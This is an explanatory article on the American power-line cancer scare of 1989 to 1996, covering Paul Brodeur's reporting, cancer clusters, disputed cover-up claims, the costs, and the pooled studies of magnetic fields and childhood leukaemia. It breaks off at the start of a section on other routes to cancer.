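# The Power-Line Cancer Scare and Its Use as a Precedent in the AI Debate

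## How power lines came to be feared as a cause of cancer

The power-line scare was a public fear that the magnetic fields around power lines and household wiring cause cancer, especially leukaemia in children. It was strongest in the United States from about 1989 to 1996. Decades of research have not established that these fields cause cancer, although nobody has fully explained a weak statistical association in the older studies. Writers on risk still cite the scare as a case of alarm that went beyond the evidence, and some now use it as a precedent in arguments about fears of artificial intelligence.

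### The fields, and how to read a study of them

A magnetic field surrounds every wire that carries current. Household current alternates 60 times a second in North America and 50 times in Europe, and the field alternates with it. This is called a power-frequency magnetic field, an extremely low frequency (ELF) field or, loosely, "EMF". Field strengths below are in microtesla (µT). American reports of the time used milligauss (10 milligauss = 1 µT).

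The magnetic field around a wire grows with the current and fades with distance; high voltage alone does not make it strong. *Electric and Magnetic Fields*, from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), lists 2.3 microteslas (µT) directly under a 69-kilovolt line and 0.7 µT at 40 feet, but 1.5 µT under a 115-kilovolt line carrying about half as much current. The largest line listed, at 345 kilovolts, gave 9.6 µT underneath and 5.6 µT at 40 feet. Inside most homes the field is a few tenths of a microtesla at most, according to Frontline's 1995 public-television documentary *Currents of Fear*. At close range, appliances can produce stronger fields than any of these, and the USDA lists 76 µT at the motor of a table saw. Wartenberg's 1996 review, *EMF Exposure*, puts exposure from older electric blankets at 2 µT for hours every night.

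Physicists found it reassuring to compare power-line fields with the Earth's magnetic field, which is about 50 µT but steady. Paul Brodeur, the journalist at the centre of the scare, told Frontline that the two were not comparable, because humans evolved in the steady field and have lived with the alternating one for only a few decades.

About 1 in 20,000 American children develop leukaemia each year, according to Retro Report's *Power of Fear*, a short documentary on the scare. Following healthy children until enough of them fell ill would take an enormous study. Epidemiologists therefore mostly use case-control studies, which compare the past exposure of children who have the disease (cases) with that of similar children who do not (controls). Suppose 20 cases lived near heavy wiring and 100 did not, while 10 controls did and 100 did not. The odds of exposure are 20/100, or 0.2, among cases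 and 10/100, or 0.1, among controls, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2. A ratio of 1 would mean no association. For a disease this rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, so 2 means roughly a doubled risk.

The estimate of 2 rests on only 30 exposed children, so it would change if a few children had lived at different addresses. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.9 to 4.5. Because that range includes 1, the study does not rule out "no association". With ten times as many children in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 1.5 to 2.6. Chance would then be a poor explanation, but a skewed choice of controls, or another hazard that happens to occur alongside heavy wiring, could still explain the result.

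### From Denver to the evening news

People opposed power lines before cancer became the concern. In January 1978 NBC filmed Minnesota protesters singing against a new high-voltage line, which a farmer called dangerous to families and livestock. In 1979 the epidemiologist Nancy Wertheimer and the physicist Ed Leeper linked childhood cancer in Denver to heavy wiring near the home. The epidemiologist David Savitz reported a similar result from the same city in 1987, and ABC carried his finding on its evening news that November. Savitz later told Retro Report that a single study could have so much influence because, where little research exists, "each study is a breakthrough, is dramatic."

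Brodeur, a staff writer at The New Yorker, covered these findings in three articles that ran there on 12, 19 and 26 June 1989. They became a book that autumn, *Currents of Death*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "Attempt to Cover Up Their Threat to Your Health". The book starts with Wertheimer plotting leukaemia deaths against a map of Denver's power lines, then moves on to miscarriages and malformed babies among women who worked at computer terminals, and to suicides in houses near power lines. Brodeur wrote that power companies denied all of this research and suppressed it where they could.

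Reviewers disagreed about how much Brodeur had shown. The Los Angeles Times reviewer found no "conclusive evidence of biological danger" in *Currents of Death* but valued it for exposing the interests that obstructed unbiased research. The Publishers Weekly reviewer found the evidence for cancer convincing. Brodeur himself said on ABC's Nightline in March 1990 that "studies show that these fields are extremely hazardous to human health." The programme referred to "an unintended tragedy of enormous proportions" and asked whether parents should keep their children away from the fields. Brodeur also appeared on NBC's Today, CBS's This Morning and CNN's Larry King Live, according to an account by the physicist Robert Park reprinted in *Currents of Fear* (2021), a post on a physics-textbook blog.

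Some newspaper coverage was cautious. On 11 July 1989 The New York Times reported that virtually all experts still saw no proof of a health threat, but that the accumulating evidence had worried many of them, and that the concern "could evaporate in the face of further research". Physics Today's *Electromagnetic fields generate a quarter-century of health worries* (2014) quotes that article alongside Park's 2010 remark that, apart from "a few crackpots", nobody had thought the fields a problem until The New Yorker ran Brodeur's series. But the fear was already growing when the series appeared; Brodeur increased it and gave people someone to blame. ABC had reported Savitz's study nationally a year and a half earlier, and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had commissioned a report on the fields' biological effects that came out at about the same time as the series.

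In 1990 a leaked draft report by the US Environmental Protection Agency on cancer and the fields made headlines. That July Brodeur published "Calamity on Meadow Street", about illness near an electrical substation in Guilford, Connecticut, and in November he published a sequel. "The Cancer at Slater School", about a school near power lines in Fresno, California, followed in December 1992. He included all three articles in *The Great Power-Line Cover-Up* (1993). Kirkus Reviews called the book's evidence compelling.

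Two features of the coverage tilted it towards alarm. The New Yorker did not print letters to the editor, so its readers never saw the corrections that the utility in Guilford and the state health department sent in about the Meadow Street articles. According to *Unfounded Fears* (Miller, 1996), a rebuttal commissioned by a committee of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), most of the disputed passages then went into the book unchanged. The press also reported findings of harm much more widely than findings of no harm. *Shock Journalism*, a hostile article by Michael Fumento in *Reason*, describes a search of a news database a few months after Swedish researchers reported a link with childhood leukaemia in 1992. The search found that 81 outlets had mentioned the Swedish work and one had mentioned two recent British studies that found no link.

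### Why a cluster persuades

Brodeur's later articles were persuasive because they described particular places. In Guilford, he wrote, 29 people had developed primary tumours of the brain or central nervous system in 21 years, and three of them were among the handful of people who had lived in adjacent houses near the substation. A woman who had lived in another house close by had a malignant tumour of the eye. To anyone who knows the street, "chance" sounds like an evasion, and Brodeur treated it as one. He described it as the heading under which doctors and scientists "file away (and avoid dealing with) cancer clusters".

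The families whom Frontline filmed in Omaha, Nebraska, reached the same conviction on their own. In February 1992 doctors diagnosed leukaemia in Julie Larm's eldest son, Kevin. At the children's hospital she met other parents, who were also shocked by how many children were sick. One of the mothers noticed the transmission towers around her neighbourhood while driving home at night. A few months later the parents saw a CBS magazine programme about magnetic fields, which featured teachers with cancer at a Californian school and the Swedish study. The health department would not investigate until they had collected names and diagnoses, so they telephoned from parent to parent and counted 11 children with cancer within a mile of a substation in seven years. They marked the cases on a map, read Brodeur on Connecticut and California, and identified four zip codes with two to three times the average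 amount of cancer. In 1994 ABC brought the Larm family to Washington, where Kevin's brother asked President Clinton about the issue on air, and Clinton promised a review.

None of this was foolish, and the health department had itself asked for the list. The problem is looking for a cause only after noticing a cluster. If, to use invented numbers, chance alone gives a neighbourhood a striking excess of childhood cancer one time in a thousand, a country with 50,000 neighbourhoods will have about 50 such places with no local cause. Parents there will notice, talk to one another and look for a reason, and because more than two million miles of power lines cross the United States, many of them will find a power line.

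The choice of boundary adds to the illusion. Nobody had fixed the limits of a mile, seven years and "all cancers" before the names came in, and other limits would have given other counts. Epidemiologists teach this error with the story of the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a bullseye around the holes. Only three of the people mapped in Omaha lived within 300 feet of a power line, and the field is very weak by that distance. Another densely populated zip code a few miles away also had power lines but had only five cases, less than half the number expected, and nobody had mapped them.

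Connecticut's health department found no cluster in Guilford, and a review by the Connecticut Academy agreed, because the illnesses on Meadow Street were of several different kinds. That matters, since a single cause usually produces a particular disease. Jauchem (1992), in *Epidemiologic Studies of Electric and Magnetic Fields and Cancer*, listed the other complaints that Brodeur's article seemed to blame on the fields, among them cysts, curvature of the spine and strep throat. (Jauchem worked for the US Air Force, one of the bodies that Brodeur accused of suppressing research, but anyone can check the list against the article.)

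The strength of the fields on the street is also disputed. Brodeur reported readings from 2 µT up to several tens of µT near the substation fence. Miller cites a consulting firm that found at most 0.65 µT at the road 20 feet from the fence, and under 0.2 µT in front of the nearest houses. The firm took at least the readings by the houses in November 1992, so they cannot show what residents were exposed to over the previous 20 years. Miller also cites the utility's records, which show that most of the lines had carried no heavy loads since 1970.

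Some clusters do reveal a cause. A few workers who cleaned vinyl chloride reactors developed angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer so rare that these cases put their risk at more than 200 times normal. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, is a similar marker of asbestos exposure. In both cases, heavily exposed people developed a disease that hardly anyone else gets. Leukaemia and brain tumours occur in every town, so a few cases beside a substation are much weaker evidence of a cause.

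### The charge of a cover-up

Asbestos was also the reason many people believed Brodeur. His 1968 New Yorker article "The Magic Mineral" followed the physician Irving Selikoff, who had traced disease among workers at a New Jersey insulation factory. Brodeur's later reporting, collected in *Outrageous Misconduct* (1985), described how the industry had treated the people it harmed. He was right about the danger to workers, and he reported it early. The industry had put sales before lives, and it had taken an outsider to make the public care. Jauchem complains that the book oversimplified the evidence on low exposures, and Fumento that it helped to spread a national asbestos scare.

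Brodeur's most committed defender is Louis Slesin, founder of the newsletter Microwave News. Slesin is not neutral, since Brodeur encouraged him to start the newsletter, drew on its reporting and thanked him first in *Currents of Death*. In *Paul Brodeur*, a Microwave News tribute written after Brodeur's death in 2023, Slesin argues that concealment went on from the beginning. The US Navy, which wanted a giant low-frequency antenna for signalling to submarines, kept its own panel's list of urgent health research from Congress and the public for two years. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, took almost eight years to commission a repeat of the first Denver study. Slesin also credits Brodeur's earlier work on microwaves with the tenfold cut in the American exposure limit in 1982, five years after Brodeur's book on the subject. The limit had not changed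 since it was first proposed in 1953.

Brodeur's charge was narrower than his titles suggest. On Frontline he objected to paid consultants who publicly declared that the epidemiology had no validity, but said he had never accused scientists paid by the utilities of falsifying data. The radiation biologist John Moulder answered in the same film that a real cover-up would require sponsors to know a study's result before funding it, and then to suppress publication in every country where anyone was working on the question.

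The evidence mostly favours Moulder. Brodeur rested his case on dozens of studies in peer-reviewed journals, and EPRI had paid for several of the findings he relied on. Slesin's examples show delay, self-interest and a reluctance to investigate, but not that anyone hid proof of harm. A dispute over the White House is less clear-cut. Brodeur wrote that Allan Bromley, science adviser to the first President Bush, had asked for the release of the Environmental Protection Agency's draft to be delayed because it would alarm the public. Bromley called this "flatly wrong" in a statement that Miller prints, saying he had only forbidden a slide that claimed more certainty than the draft did. Even by his own account, then, Bromley blocked a public statement partly because it would frighten people. Whether that was censorship or ordinary care depends on whether the slide overstated the evidence.

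Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was an awkward opponent for Brodeur because he took the possible risk seriously. He had co-written the Office of Technology Assessment report and proposed "prudent avoidance", meaning cheap steps to keep people out of the fields while research went on. Yet his six-page review of *Currents of Death* in Scientific American, as Slesin quotes it, called the accusations "ravings from an extremist fringe". He had some cause for irritation, because Brodeur had quoted his report's statement that the evidence no longer allowed anyone to rule out a risk but, as Reason points out, left off the end of the sentence, which said the evidence gave no basis for asserting a significant risk. Slesin's tribute is similarly selective, quoting the report on biological effects but omitting its warning that such an effect need not matter to health.

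Slesin answered Morgan by pointing out that EPRI had given Morgan and his university more than $300,000 to study the fields, a little over a year before the review. Morgan replied that funding had never shaped his views, and that Brodeur was the one who earned a living from books on the subject. Neither man's argument bears on whether Morgan read the evidence correctly.

Gary Taubes, a science journalist who attacked the scare in The Atlantic in 1994, argued that scientists on both sides were discussing rare diseases and an added risk that was "almost infinitesimal" compared with the risks of driving or smoking. The leukaemia figure supports his point for any one family, since a doubled risk would mean 2 children in 20,000 a year instead of 1. But Wartenberg observed that nearly everyone is exposed, so even a small risk could produce many cases across a country. David Carpenter, a public-health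 dean in New York who had pressed the issue since the 1980s, told Frontline that the fields might account for up to 15% of childhood cancers. His estimate assumes that the association is causal, which was in dispute.

Park, who represented the American Physical Society in Washington, ridiculed the fear of power lines. As early as August 1989 he wrote in his newsletter of "an epidemic of electrophobia", and he continued to mock Brodeur for two decades. He also argued that the fields are too weak to break chemical bonds and so cannot damage DNA. Slesin agrees that the fields are too weak to break chemical bonds but says this doesn't settle the matter, because they might act on cells in some other way.

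Slesin cites the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which in 2001 classed the fields as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" (its Group 2B), as proof that Wertheimer "had been right all along". But the category grades the strength of evidence, and "possibly" is a weak grade. His better argument is that power lines have no marker disease. He writes that even with mesothelioma as a clue, science needed about 50 years to establish the danger of asbestos, and that a small risk of a common kind of cancer could stay hidden much longer. That is a good reason not to declare the risk zero, but it is not evidence that the risk exists. Nor is Brodeur's record on asbestos, which may justify suspicion of an industry. The relative risk is usually put at about 5 for asbestos and 10 for smoking, while studies that found any increased risk around power lines typically reported 1.5 to 2.5.

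### What the fear cost

Local voters and officials acted first. *Can Power Lines Give You Cancer?* (Kirkpatrick, 1990), in Fortune, reported that 65% of voters in Whatcom County, Washington, had approved limits on new high-voltage lines that November, and that school boards in Florida and elsewhere were closing off parts of their grounds. A New Jersey utility shelved a 10-mile line after residents organised against it. California allowed utilities to spend up to 4% of the construction cost of a new line on reducing its magnetic field. New York and Florida set limits of 20 µT at the edge of a line's right-of-way, but these changed little because most lines already met them.

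In a 2002 newsletter item, reproduced in Emory University's *Supplement to "Voodoo Science" reading*, Park wrote that no lawsuit based on health effects of the fields had ever succeeded. But according to *Health Effects of Electromagnetic Fields* (2000), courts in several states let property owners claim for a fall in value whether or not the fields harm health, so a utility there could owe money even if only fear had lowered the price. Wartenberg found the research on how far prices fell inconclusive, though it suggested some effect, and noted that buyers stayed away partly because they expected other buyers to be afraid.

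The best-known estimate of the total cost comes from H. Keith Florig of the research institute Resources for the Future, who published *Containing the costs of the EMF problem* in Science in 1992. He estimated that measures to reduce exposure cost over $1 billion a year. He also told Congress that burying every line that worried activists would cost about $200 billion, but nobody ever spent that money. A total of about $25 billion for the whole scare is often repeated, but searches have found no source or calculation behind it. It also fits poorly with Florig's estimate, because at $1 billion a year the scare would have taken 25 years to cost that much, but its height lasted only about seven.

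Research accounted for a small share of the cost. In 1992 Congress authorised a five-year, $65 million programme, with industry to pay half. The programme ran for four years and spent about $41 million, a National Academies committee estimated. The committee thought the shortfall in time and money was one reason the programme had not produced a more definite answer.

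## What the studies of childhood leukaemia measured and found

Epidemiologists have had to estimate what the magnetic field in a child's bedroom was before the child fell ill, using the wires outside, a meter reading taken years later or a power company's old load records. These methods often give different results for which children had high exposure, and this causes much of the conflict between studies.

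### Denver and the wire code

In *Electrical wiring configurations and childhood cancer*, Wertheimer and Leeper (1979) compared 344 Denver-area children who had died of cancer between 1950 and 1973 with 344 living children of similar age. They relied only on the wiring outside each child's homes, which they rated as high-current or low-current. A home counted as high-current if it stood within 40 m of thick distribution wires or of six or more thin ones, within 20 m of a smaller group of thin wires or a high-voltage line, or within 15 m of the first stretch of 240-volt wire from a transformer. Later versions of this rating, known as the wire code, had up to five classes, from buried cables to a "very high current configuration".

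*Electromagnetic fields and cancer risks* (1992) gives the ratio for leukaemia as 2.98, with a 95% interval from 1.72 to 5.15. Chance alone would rarely produce a ratio that high. But the raters knew which addresses belonged to dead children, and when unsure they could have leaned towards "high" without meaning to. *Electrical wiring configurations and childhood leukemia in Rhode Island* (1980), a repeat of the study in another state, compared 119 leukaemia patients with 240 controls and found no relationship between leukaemia and nearby power lines.

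Savitz returned to Denver with a better design. For *Case-control study of childhood cancer and exposure to 60-Hz magnetic fields* (1988), he sought all 356 children in the area diagnosed with cancer from 1976 to 1983, found controls by dialling random telephone numbers, and added measurements inside the homes. Cancer was again more common near heavy wiring. The measurements were much weaker evidence, because his team had them for only 128 of the children with cancer, 36 of whom had leukaemia. *Exposure to extremely low-frequency magnetic fields and childhood cancer* (Seomun, Lee and Park, 2021) lists five of those 36 in homes that measured 0.2 µT or more, against 16 of 207 controls. These counts give an odds ratio of about 1.9, with a confidence interval from about 0.7 to 5.6.

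In Los Angeles in 1991, another team recorded fields for 24 hours and again found that leukaemia was associated with the wire code but not clearly with the measured field, according to the research database EMF-Portal. Epidemiologists came to call this the wire-code paradox. The National Research Council's *Possible Health Effects of Exposure to Residential Electric and Magnetic Fields* (1997) reported an excess of childhood leukaemia of about 1.5-fold in homes with high wire codes, but no excess for average fields measured in homes.

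Each way of estimating exposure has its own fault:

- A spot measurement lasts minutes and depends on how much current the neighbourhood is drawing at the time.
- A 24- or 48-hour recording evens out the daily swings, but it still samples only a day or two, usually after the diagnosis, and the family has to let the researchers in.
- A calculated field uses the distance to a power line, the line's design and the load it carried in a given year. It can reach into the past without anyone's consent, but it leaves out household wiring and appliances.
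- A wire code needs no consent either and changes little over the years, but it is crude. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) notes that wire codes generally misclassify many homes.

The paradox had two possible explanations. The wire code, though crude, may have been a better guide to years of exposure than a single day's recording. Or heavy wiring may have been associated with something else about a street, such as its age, its traffic or its residents' income.

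### Sweden, the United States and Britain

For the Swedish study that made headlines in 1992 and appeared in full in 1993, Maria Feychting and Anders Ahlbom used records and calculations that did not require them to visit or telephone anyone. They took children who had lived in the corridors along high-voltage lines between 1960 and 1985, found the cancer cases in a national register, and calculated the magnetic field in each home from the past load on the line. A later reanalysis by Ahlbom, Day and colleagues (2000), *A pooled analysis of magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia*, found that five of the 36 Swedish children with leukaemia had lived at 0.4 µT or more, compared with 1.5 expected from the exposure of the controls. The estimated relative risk was 3.74, with a confidence interval from 1.23 to 11.37.

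Nobody had to agree to take part, so refusals could not distort this result, but it depends on five children. Amoon, Crespi and colleagues point out in *Proximity to overhead power lines and childhood leukaemia* (2018) that the association appeared only in single-family houses. Calculated fields matched measured ones better in houses than in apartments, so a real effect should be clearest in houses, but five cases split by type of home are still weak evidence.

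In the United States, Martha Linet of the National Cancer Institute led *Residential exposure to magnetic fields and acute lymphoblastic leukemia in children* (1997). Her team enrolled 638 children with this leukaemia, the most common type in childhood, and 620 controls, and measured the magnetic fields in their current and former homes. Linet told CancerNetwork that the study showed no evidence of an increased risk at the levels "experienced by most children in this country". Results for the few children with higher exposures were inconsistent. In the counts that Seomun and colleagues reproduce, ten cases and two controls lived at 0.4 to 0.5 µT, an odds ratio of 6.41. Above 0.5 µT there were five of each, and the odds ratio was 1.01. If the fields caused leukaemia, the risk would not be expected to disappear at higher exposure, but both groups were too small for either ratio to be strong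 evidence.

The British study, *Exposure to power-frequency magnetic fields and the risk of childhood cancer* (1999), covered England, Wales and Scotland and drew its controls at random from health-service lists. The investigators usually measured the field for under two hours first, then recorded it for 48 hours if that reading or the type of home suggested a high field. They had measurements for 1,073 children with leukaemia and the same number of controls. Only eight of these children, five cases and three controls, lived at 0.4 µT or more. The resulting ratio was 1.68, with an interval from 0.40 to 7.10.

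### Putting the records together

Ahlbom and colleagues dealt with the small numbers by combining the individual records of nine studies from nine countries, including the Swedish, American and British ones. They fixed their definitions and cut-off points before they began, and before several of the studies had results, which guarded against choosing a threshold because it gave a striking answer.

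The pooled studies included 3,247 children with leukaemia and 10,400 controls, but only 44 of the cases and 62 of the controls had lived in average magnetic fields of 0.4 µT or more. Based on the controls' exposure, about 24 cases would have been expected at that level, so the excess was about 20 children. The relative risk was 2.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.27 to 3.13. Below 0.4 µT, where more than 99% of the children lived, the relative risk was close to 1.

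In the same year the epidemiologist Sander Greenland and colleagues pooled 12 studies and reported a ratio of 1.68 (interval 1.23 to 2.31) at 0.3 µT or more. The two analyses included some of the same studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

More than half of the excess in the Ahlbom analysis came from Linet's American study, which had reported no link. It contributed 17 highly exposed cases, when fewer than five would be expected from the controls. Ahlbom and colleagues had adjusted its data to match the other studies, using one home per child and the year before diagnosis. They had also switched to geometric means, which give less weight to brief peaks than ordinary averages do. With ordinary averages, the ratio for all the studies that used measurements fell from 1.87 to 1.59. Without Linet's study, the overall ratio was 1.68, and the lower end of its confidence interval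 was 1.00.

The wire-code paradox disappeared in the pooled analysis. In the newer Canadian and American data, the ratio for children in the highest wire-code class was 1.24, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.87, and in the American data alone it was below 1. The median field in that class was only 0.11 µT, so most children in "very high current" homes were exposed to fields far weaker than those at which any excess appeared. If wire codes had been the better record of long-term exposure, their link with leukaemia should have persisted. Ahlbom and colleagues could not say why the earlier studies had found the link, but noted that both Denver studies were open to considerable bias.

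### Four explanations for a doubled risk

Chance is a poor explanation for the pooled result, since it would produce an excess that large only about twice in a thousand tries. Selection bias is more plausible. Families near heavy wiring tend to be poorer, and poorer families are less likely to let a stranger take measurements in their bedrooms. Parents of a sick child have a strong reason to take part whatever their income, so poorer families would be underrepresented mainly among the healthy children.

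Unequal participation can produce an apparent risk where none exists, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 10% of all children are highly exposed and that exposure has no effect. Of 100 children with leukaemia, all of whom take part, 10 are exposed and 90 are not, so the odds of exposure are 10/90, or 0.111. The researchers approach 1,000 healthy children as controls, of whom 100 are exposed and 900 are not. Half of the exposed families and 80% of the others agree to take part, which gives 50 exposed controls and 720 unexposed ones. The odds among the controls are 50/720, or 0.069. Dividing 0.111 by 0.069 gives an odds ratio of 1.6.

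When every case takes part, the false ratio is the participation rate among unexposed controls divided by the rate among exposed controls, here 80/50. It does not shrink as the study grows. A ratio of 2 would require exposed controls to take part at half the rate of unexposed controls.

There is evidence of selection bias in these studies. In the American study, the controls were generally better off than the cases. When researchers left out families who had only partly cooperated, the estimated risks tended to rise, which suggests that refusals had also pushed the estimates up. In Britain, measured fields were moderately associated with deprivation. Ahlbom and colleagues concluded that selection bias may account for some of the increase.

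Selection bias from refusals to take part cannot easily account for the whole association. The Nordic studies used registers and calculated fields, which left little room for this bias, and together they gave a ratio of 2.13. That result is the best argument against dismissing the association as a product of refusals. But it depends on eight highly exposed cases, and its confidence interval runs from 0.93 to 4.88. Five of those cases were Swedish and none were Norwegian, although Norway had ten highly exposed controls.

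Confounding would mean that another cause of leukaemia is more common where fields are strong. Ahlbom and colleagues adjusted for social class, moving house, type of dwelling, urban living and traffic exhaust, and the result hardly changed. Since so little is known about what causes childhood leukaemia, they could not rule out an unmeasured factor. But that factor would have to accompany strong fields both in the Nordic studies, where they came mainly from high-voltage lines, and in the other studies, where much of the field may have come from household wiring, ground currents and appliances.

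The remaining explanation is that magnetic fields do raise the risk. If so, the true increase could be larger than the one observed, because random errors in estimating exposure usually pull a risk ratio towards 1. However, the ratio did not rise steadily with the strength of the field. It was 1.60 at 0.3 to 0.4 µT, 2.54 at 0.4 to 0.5 µT and 1.75 above 0.5 µT, though there were too few children in these groups to rule out a steady rise.

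### The association shrinks

Later studies did not establish a real effect. *Pooled analysis of recent studies on magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia* (Kheifets, Ahlbom and colleagues, 2010) combined seven newer studies covering 10,865 cases. At 0.3 µT or more the ratio was 1.44, with an interval from 0.88 to 2.36. Only 26 cases were that highly exposed, and 11 of them came from a clearly flawed Brazilian study. It had left out families who moved after the diagnosis, which is common in Brazil because parents move close to the hospital, and it had trouble tracing controls. As a result, 94% of its controls had lived in a single home, against 54% of its cases. Kheifets and colleagues suspected that this study lowered their estimate. Without it, the ratio at 0.4 µT or more was 2.02, almost the same as the figure from 2000, but the interval ran from 0.87 to 4.69.

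A British study supplied 89% of the cases in that analysis but almost none of the information, because it had only two cases and one control at 0.4 µT or more. On its own, it gave a ratio of 2.0 at that threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 µT added one control and reduced the ratio to 0.98. Schmiedel and Blettner (2010) used this example in *The association between extremely low-frequency electromagnetic fields and childhood leukaemia in epidemiology* to argue that more studies of the same kind would add nothing to what is known, and asked whether "enough is enough".

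The next pooled analysis, *Pooled analysis of recent studies of magnetic fields and childhood leukemia* (Amoon et al., 2021), combined four studies with 24,994 cases and 30,769 controls and found no association, with an odds ratio of 1.01 at 0.4 µT or more. This result is less decisive than the totals make it look, because strong fields are as rare in recent studies as in old ones. A British study from 2015, with more than 17,000 leukaemia cases, had two cases and one control at that level. A Californian study had 17 cases and 11 controls, a ratio of about 1.5. When Amoon's group combined three successive pooled analyses, the ratio was 1.45, with an interval from 0.95 to 2.20.

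Brabant, Geerinck and colleagues (2022), in *Exposure to magnetic fields and childhood leukemia*, reached a more worrying conclusion, that magnetic fields above 0.4 µT can increase the risk of childhood leukaemia. They combined the published results of 21 studies, old and new, and found an odds ratio of 1.26 (confidence interval 1.06 to 1.49). In the 12 studies with suitable field data, the odds ratio for exposure above 0.4 µT was 1.37.

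This conflicts with the 2021 result less than it seems to. When Brabant and colleagues split the studies by whether exposure ended before 2000, the ratio was 1.51 for the earlier studies and 1.04 for the later ones, so an average of the two describes neither period. Their overall figure also combines wire codes, distances and fields. It uses a threshold of 0.2 µT for fields, although their analysis of fields alone found no increased risk between 0.2 and 0.4 µT. Their highest ratio, 2.75, was for electric blankets, but studies of blanket use depend largely on what parents remember, and the parents of a sick child may try harder to remember.

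In 2005 Gerald Draper and colleagues reported that British children born within 200 m of a high-voltage line had 1.69 times the odds of leukaemia of those born more than 600 m away. Some excess seemed to extend as far as 600 m, but the field from a line is very weak beyond 100 m, so the magnetic field did not cause any excess at those distances. British researchers later extended the study to 2008 and found that the risk had declined in the later decades.

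Amoon and colleagues then pooled 11 studies of how far children lived from power lines, with 29,049 cases. Children within 50 m of a line of 200 kilovolts or more had a ratio of 1.33, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.93, and those farther away had no excess. Adjusting for calculated magnetic fields did not weaken the association, which suggests that something else about living close to a large line could be responsible. They found no clear decline in the association over time once they left out the British data.

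The decline matters because a field of 0.4 µT was physically the same in 2000 as in 1970, so if it caused leukaemia then, it should have continued to. A declining association fits better with a selection bias that newer designs have reduced, since many recent studies use registers and don't need consent. But the older Nordic studies also used registers, and they found a ratio of about 2. Selection bias in the studies that took measurements in homes, plus chance in a small number of Nordic cases, would explain most of the findings. A small real effect remains possible, because none of the recent results is precise enough to exclude one.

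Crespi, Sudan and colleagues (2024) tried to settle the question with a different design in *International study of childhood leukemia in residences near electrical transformer rooms*. Some apartment buildings have a transformer on a lower floor, and the field in the flat directly above it is typically 4 to 10 times the usual level. Neighbours in the same building tend to have similar incomes and breathe the same air, and researchers can classify each flat from plans or the street without asking the family. This removes most of the selection bias and much of the confounding. The team approached 35 countries, and five took part. They found three highly exposed children with leukaemia. The relative risk was 1.1, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.8, which is compatible with both no effect and a doubled or tripled risk.

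Recent reviews take much the same position. Emeny, Butow and colleagues (2025), in *Causes of Childhood Cancer*, called the evidence on electromagnetic fields and childhood leukaemia mixed, and the evidence on traffic pollution and household pesticides strong. Pasqual, Kunzmann and colleagues (October 2026), in *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer*, still listed the fields among the agents with limited evidence for childhood leukaemia. Their table of suspected causes of childhood cancer that IARC has prioritised for evaluation between 2025 and 2029 does not include the fields.

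### How many cases a real effect would explain

Suppose the association is causal after all. The share of all cases that the fields would then account for depends on how many children are exposed as well as on the size of the risk. If *p* is the proportion of children exposed and *RR* is the relative risk, the share is

*p*(*RR* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*RR* − 1)).

With the figures from 2000, *p* is 0.008 and *RR* is 2. The numerator is then 0.008, the denominator is 1.008, and the share is about 0.8%, or 8 of every 1,000 cases of childhood leukaemia. With the later combined ratio of 1.45, the numerator falls to 0.0036 and the share to just under 0.4%, or about 4 of every 1,000 cases.

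Magnetic fields could account for a larger share of cases where strong fields are common. In the studies that Brabant and colleagues reviewed, 0.3% of children in high-income countries lived in fields above 0.4 µT, compared with 11.6% in a few studies from Iran and Mexico. If those samples were typical and strong fields really doubled the risk, fields would account for about a tenth of the cases there. Those are big assumptions, and Kheifets and colleagues had excluded the Iranian study because it drew its subjects from hospitals and had problems with its field calculations.

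For the United States, the formula can be used to check Carpenter's suggestion that the fields might account for up to 15% of childhood cancers. Even if strong fields doubled the risk of every type of childhood cancer, about 18% of children would have to live in them to produce that 15%. In the pooled data, fewer than 1% lived in fields of 0.4 µT or more.

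## Physics, laboratory tests and the verdicts of review panels

The studies of children could not separate a small real effect from bias and chance. Review panels therefore gave a lot of weight to whether a household magnetic field can affect a living cell and whether animals in much stronger fields get cancer.

### Can so weak a field do anything?

Two physicists at Yale, Robert Adair and William Bennett, argued that the fields from power lines cannot cause cancer. X-rays cause cancer because each photon, or packet of radiation, has enough energy to damage DNA. A photon's energy is proportional to its frequency. In *Cancer and Power Lines*, Bennett (1994) calculated that a single photon would need a frequency above 6 trillion cycles a second to break up a biological molecule. Household current, at 50 or 60 cycles a second, is too slow by a factor of at least 10 billion.

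The field could still act by driving currents through the body. An alternating magnetic field induces an electric field in anything that conducts, including flesh. Around a circular loop of tissue, the strength of that electric field is

π*rfB*,

where *r* is the radius of the loop in metres, *f* the number of cycles a second and *B* the magnetic field in tesla. For a loop 20 cm across and a field of 1 µT at 60 cycles, the answer is about 0.00002 volts per metre. But every cell is already full of electrical noise, because heat keeps its charged particles moving at random. Adair estimated this noise with a standard formula from electronics. For a cube of tissue the size of a cell it comes to about 0.02 volts per metre, 1,000 times the induced field. Most homes have magnetic fields well below 1 µT, so the real gap is usually wider.

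A radio can pick out a faint station from noise by responding only to a narrow band of frequencies, and some researchers suggested that cells might resonate in a similar way. Bennett answered that noise falls only with the square root of the bandwidth. To cut noise by a factor of 1,000, a cell would have to narrow its band by a factor of a million, from the 100 cycles a second he had assumed to one ten-thousandth of a cycle a second. A cell tuned that finely to American current at 60 cycles a second would not respond to European current at 50, yet studies on both continents had reported a link with leukaemia.

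Another proposal, from James Weaver and Dean Astumian, was that large groups of connected cells average out the noise. Bennett thought the connections between cells resist current too much for that to work on a large scale, and pointed out that the white blood cells affected in leukaemia are not connected in this way. He conceded that nobody had directly measured thermal noise in a cell, and he did not know what bandwidth a real cell responds to.

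This is a strong argument against any mechanism that depends on the induced electric field, but it can only cover mechanisms that someone has thought of. Slesin's tribute to Brodeur in Microwave News includes a good example of this limitation. In 2014 German researchers reported in Nature that robins lost their sense of direction in a city's weak electromagnetic noise, at levels that the geophysicist Joseph Kirschvink described as far below anything previously thought "biophysically plausible". But the noise was at radio frequencies, and migrating birds have a magnetic compass that it could disturb. Nobody has found a comparable sensitivity to power-frequency fields that would lead to leukaemia.

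### Other routes to cancer

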